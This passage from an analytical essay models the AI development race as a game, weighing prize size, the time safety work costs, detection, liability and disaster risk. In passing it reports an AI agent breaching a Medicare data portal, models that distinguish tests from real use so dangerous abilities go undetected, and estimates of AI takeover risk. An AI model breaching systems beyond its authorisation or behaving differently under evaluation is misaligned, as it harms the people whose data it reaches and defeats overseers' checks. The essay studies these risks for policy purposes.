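If winning were worth as much as Anthropic is now, a five-year race would be short and a race lasting until 2050 would be long. A three-year race would be short even if winning were worth only a ninth of that. The 27 percent is a rough guide, partly because the formulas behind it leave out a conditionally safe developer's risk of a setback.

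Revenue also overstates what developers gain from their customers, because developers spend so much on computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, about 20 years of revenue at the rate of those nine months. If the table used profits instead, the prize would look larger by comparison and the race would look shorter.

### How much time does safety cost?

Developers don't publish how much faster they would go without safety work, so the value of the speed advantage s here is only illustrative. Suppose safety work takes up 75 days of a careful developer's year, the midpoint of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period. The developer then makes progress on 290 days while a careless rival makes progress on all 365, so s is 365/290, or about 1.26.

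If a careful developer loses a share d of the year, then 1/s = 1 − d, and the short-race dilemma zone for two developers runs from d to (2 + d)/3.

| Days lost per year | Speed advantage s | Everyone gains from safety above | Safe development spreads above (two developers) | Safe development spreads above (three developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 75 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
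| 150 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The lower boundary equals the share of the year that safety takes up. Developers who give up a fifth of their time need to avoid at least a one in five chance of ruin for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. At a risk of 10 percent, a rule that took 20 days a year would raise their payoffs, and one that took 75 days would lower them. The upper boundary moves only a third as far, so the zone shifts upwards and narrows as safety takes more time.

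A 75-day wait would probably delay progress by less than 75 days, since research continues in the meantime. A company that trained two much stronger models in a year might have to wait twice, which would bring it closer to the 150-day row.

The lower boundary would also be much lower if developers compared their total earnings instead of their earnings per round.

### Does unsafe work come to light?

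In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026).

If unsafe work typically takes three months to come to light, the chance of detecting it in each round of the model is about 33 percent when a round lasts a month and about 8 percent when it lasts a week. In the long-race example, the problem switches from too little caution to too much once that chance exceeds about 18 percent. The model therefore predicts too much caution with monthly rounds and too little with weekly ones, even though the choice of round length is arbitrary.

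The true probability is likely lower than the Medicare case suggests, because nobody can time incidents that never came to light. Tests may also be catching less than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

A developer that reports its own incident months later may also lose few customers, which would make detection a weaker penalty than the model assumes.

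### Who pays when something goes wrong?

In the basic race model, an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses everything it has earned. Legal penalties have so far been far smaller. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that Anthropic has begun paying authors from a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement is less than 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue over nine months and less than a thousandth of its market value. Because the case concerned copyright, it is a poor guide to what a court would award after an accident.

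Dealing with regulators could become more expensive for AI companies. The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A lawsuit described in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) could harm developers far more. Several nonprofits are asking a court to block five companies from developing the most advanced models any further. If they succeeded, careful and careless developers would both have to stop, so the threat gives a company little reason to be more careful than its rivals.

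Models with public harm or shared ruin fit present concerns better than the basic model, in which a disaster destroys one company and leaves its rivals unharmed. When an agent breaks into a government health system, the harm falls first on the government and patients, and the developer may bear little of it. A takeover of the kind Christiano fears would ruin everyone, including the developer's competitors. The disaster in the basic model could still happen, for instance if customers abandoned a company after a serious accident.

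### One race, several or none?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption that a race to AGI is under way. They argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. AI that let its owner dominate everyone else would be such a goal, but they doubt that the first developer of AGI would gain that much power. If they are right, the losers can catch up and the prize is small, so the contest would count as a long race in the model even if AGI arrived next year.

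Theft could shrink the prize too. Christiano told Patel that leading developers' security is too weak, and that very powerful systems, or the methods for building them, might well leak or be stolen. A winner whose system is stolen has only a brief advantage. But weak security makes it harder for the leader to stop for safety, because a thief could carry on with the same system.

Companies act as though their rivals' speed matters. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is only weak evidence of a race for supremacy, since companies in ordinary markets also keep secrets.

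AI development may also be many races at once. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The race to automate one kind of work could be nearly over while another has years to go.

Even the contest to automate AI research has stages. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If reaching each stage helps a developer reach the next one faster, developers face a chain of short races in which a small early lead can grow. But if rivals reach every stage within weeks of each other, no stage carries a large prize, and the chain behaves more like a long race.

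Safe products may also sell better, whereas the race model gives the faster developer more of the market unless customers catch it being unsafe. Suppose that in a long race, safety costs a developer a tenth of its sales and unsafe work carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything. If safe products were just attractive enough to make up for arriving later, so that a safe and an unsafe developer split the market evenly, a developer with a safe rival would gain nothing by turning unsafe.

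In a short race, the extra sales from a reputation for safety are worth too little to change a developer's choice directly, but they can pay for computing power. A careful developer that lost 75 days a year would need to progress 26 percent faster on the remaining days to keep up, and the extra sales would have to be large to pay for that. Safety also helps a company's sales less if the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident.

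### The probability of disaster

The probability that careless development ends in disaster matters most and is the least known. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Gan's main scenario assumes 75 percent. The model's p_r differs somewhat from both figures because it concerns a single careless developer's own losses.

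The risk estimates vary so widely that a safety rule could be harmful, necessary or unnecessary, depending on which estimate is right. If safety work slows developers by 75 days a year and each developer risks only its own earnings, a 10 percent risk falls in the innovation zone, where a rule would make developers worse off. At 40 percent, they would need a rule. At 75 percent, safe development would just about spread without a rule with two developers, but not with three.

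Misjudging the size of the prize would matter less, because a three-year race counts as short across a wide range of prize values. It would change the answer only if winning brought almost no lasting benefit, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect is the case.

Who would suffer the disaster matters nearly as much as how likely it is. If each of three developers could independently cause a disaster that ruins all three, they gain from safety once the risk per developer exceeds about 7 percent instead of 21. A risk of 10 percent would then justify losing 75 days a year.
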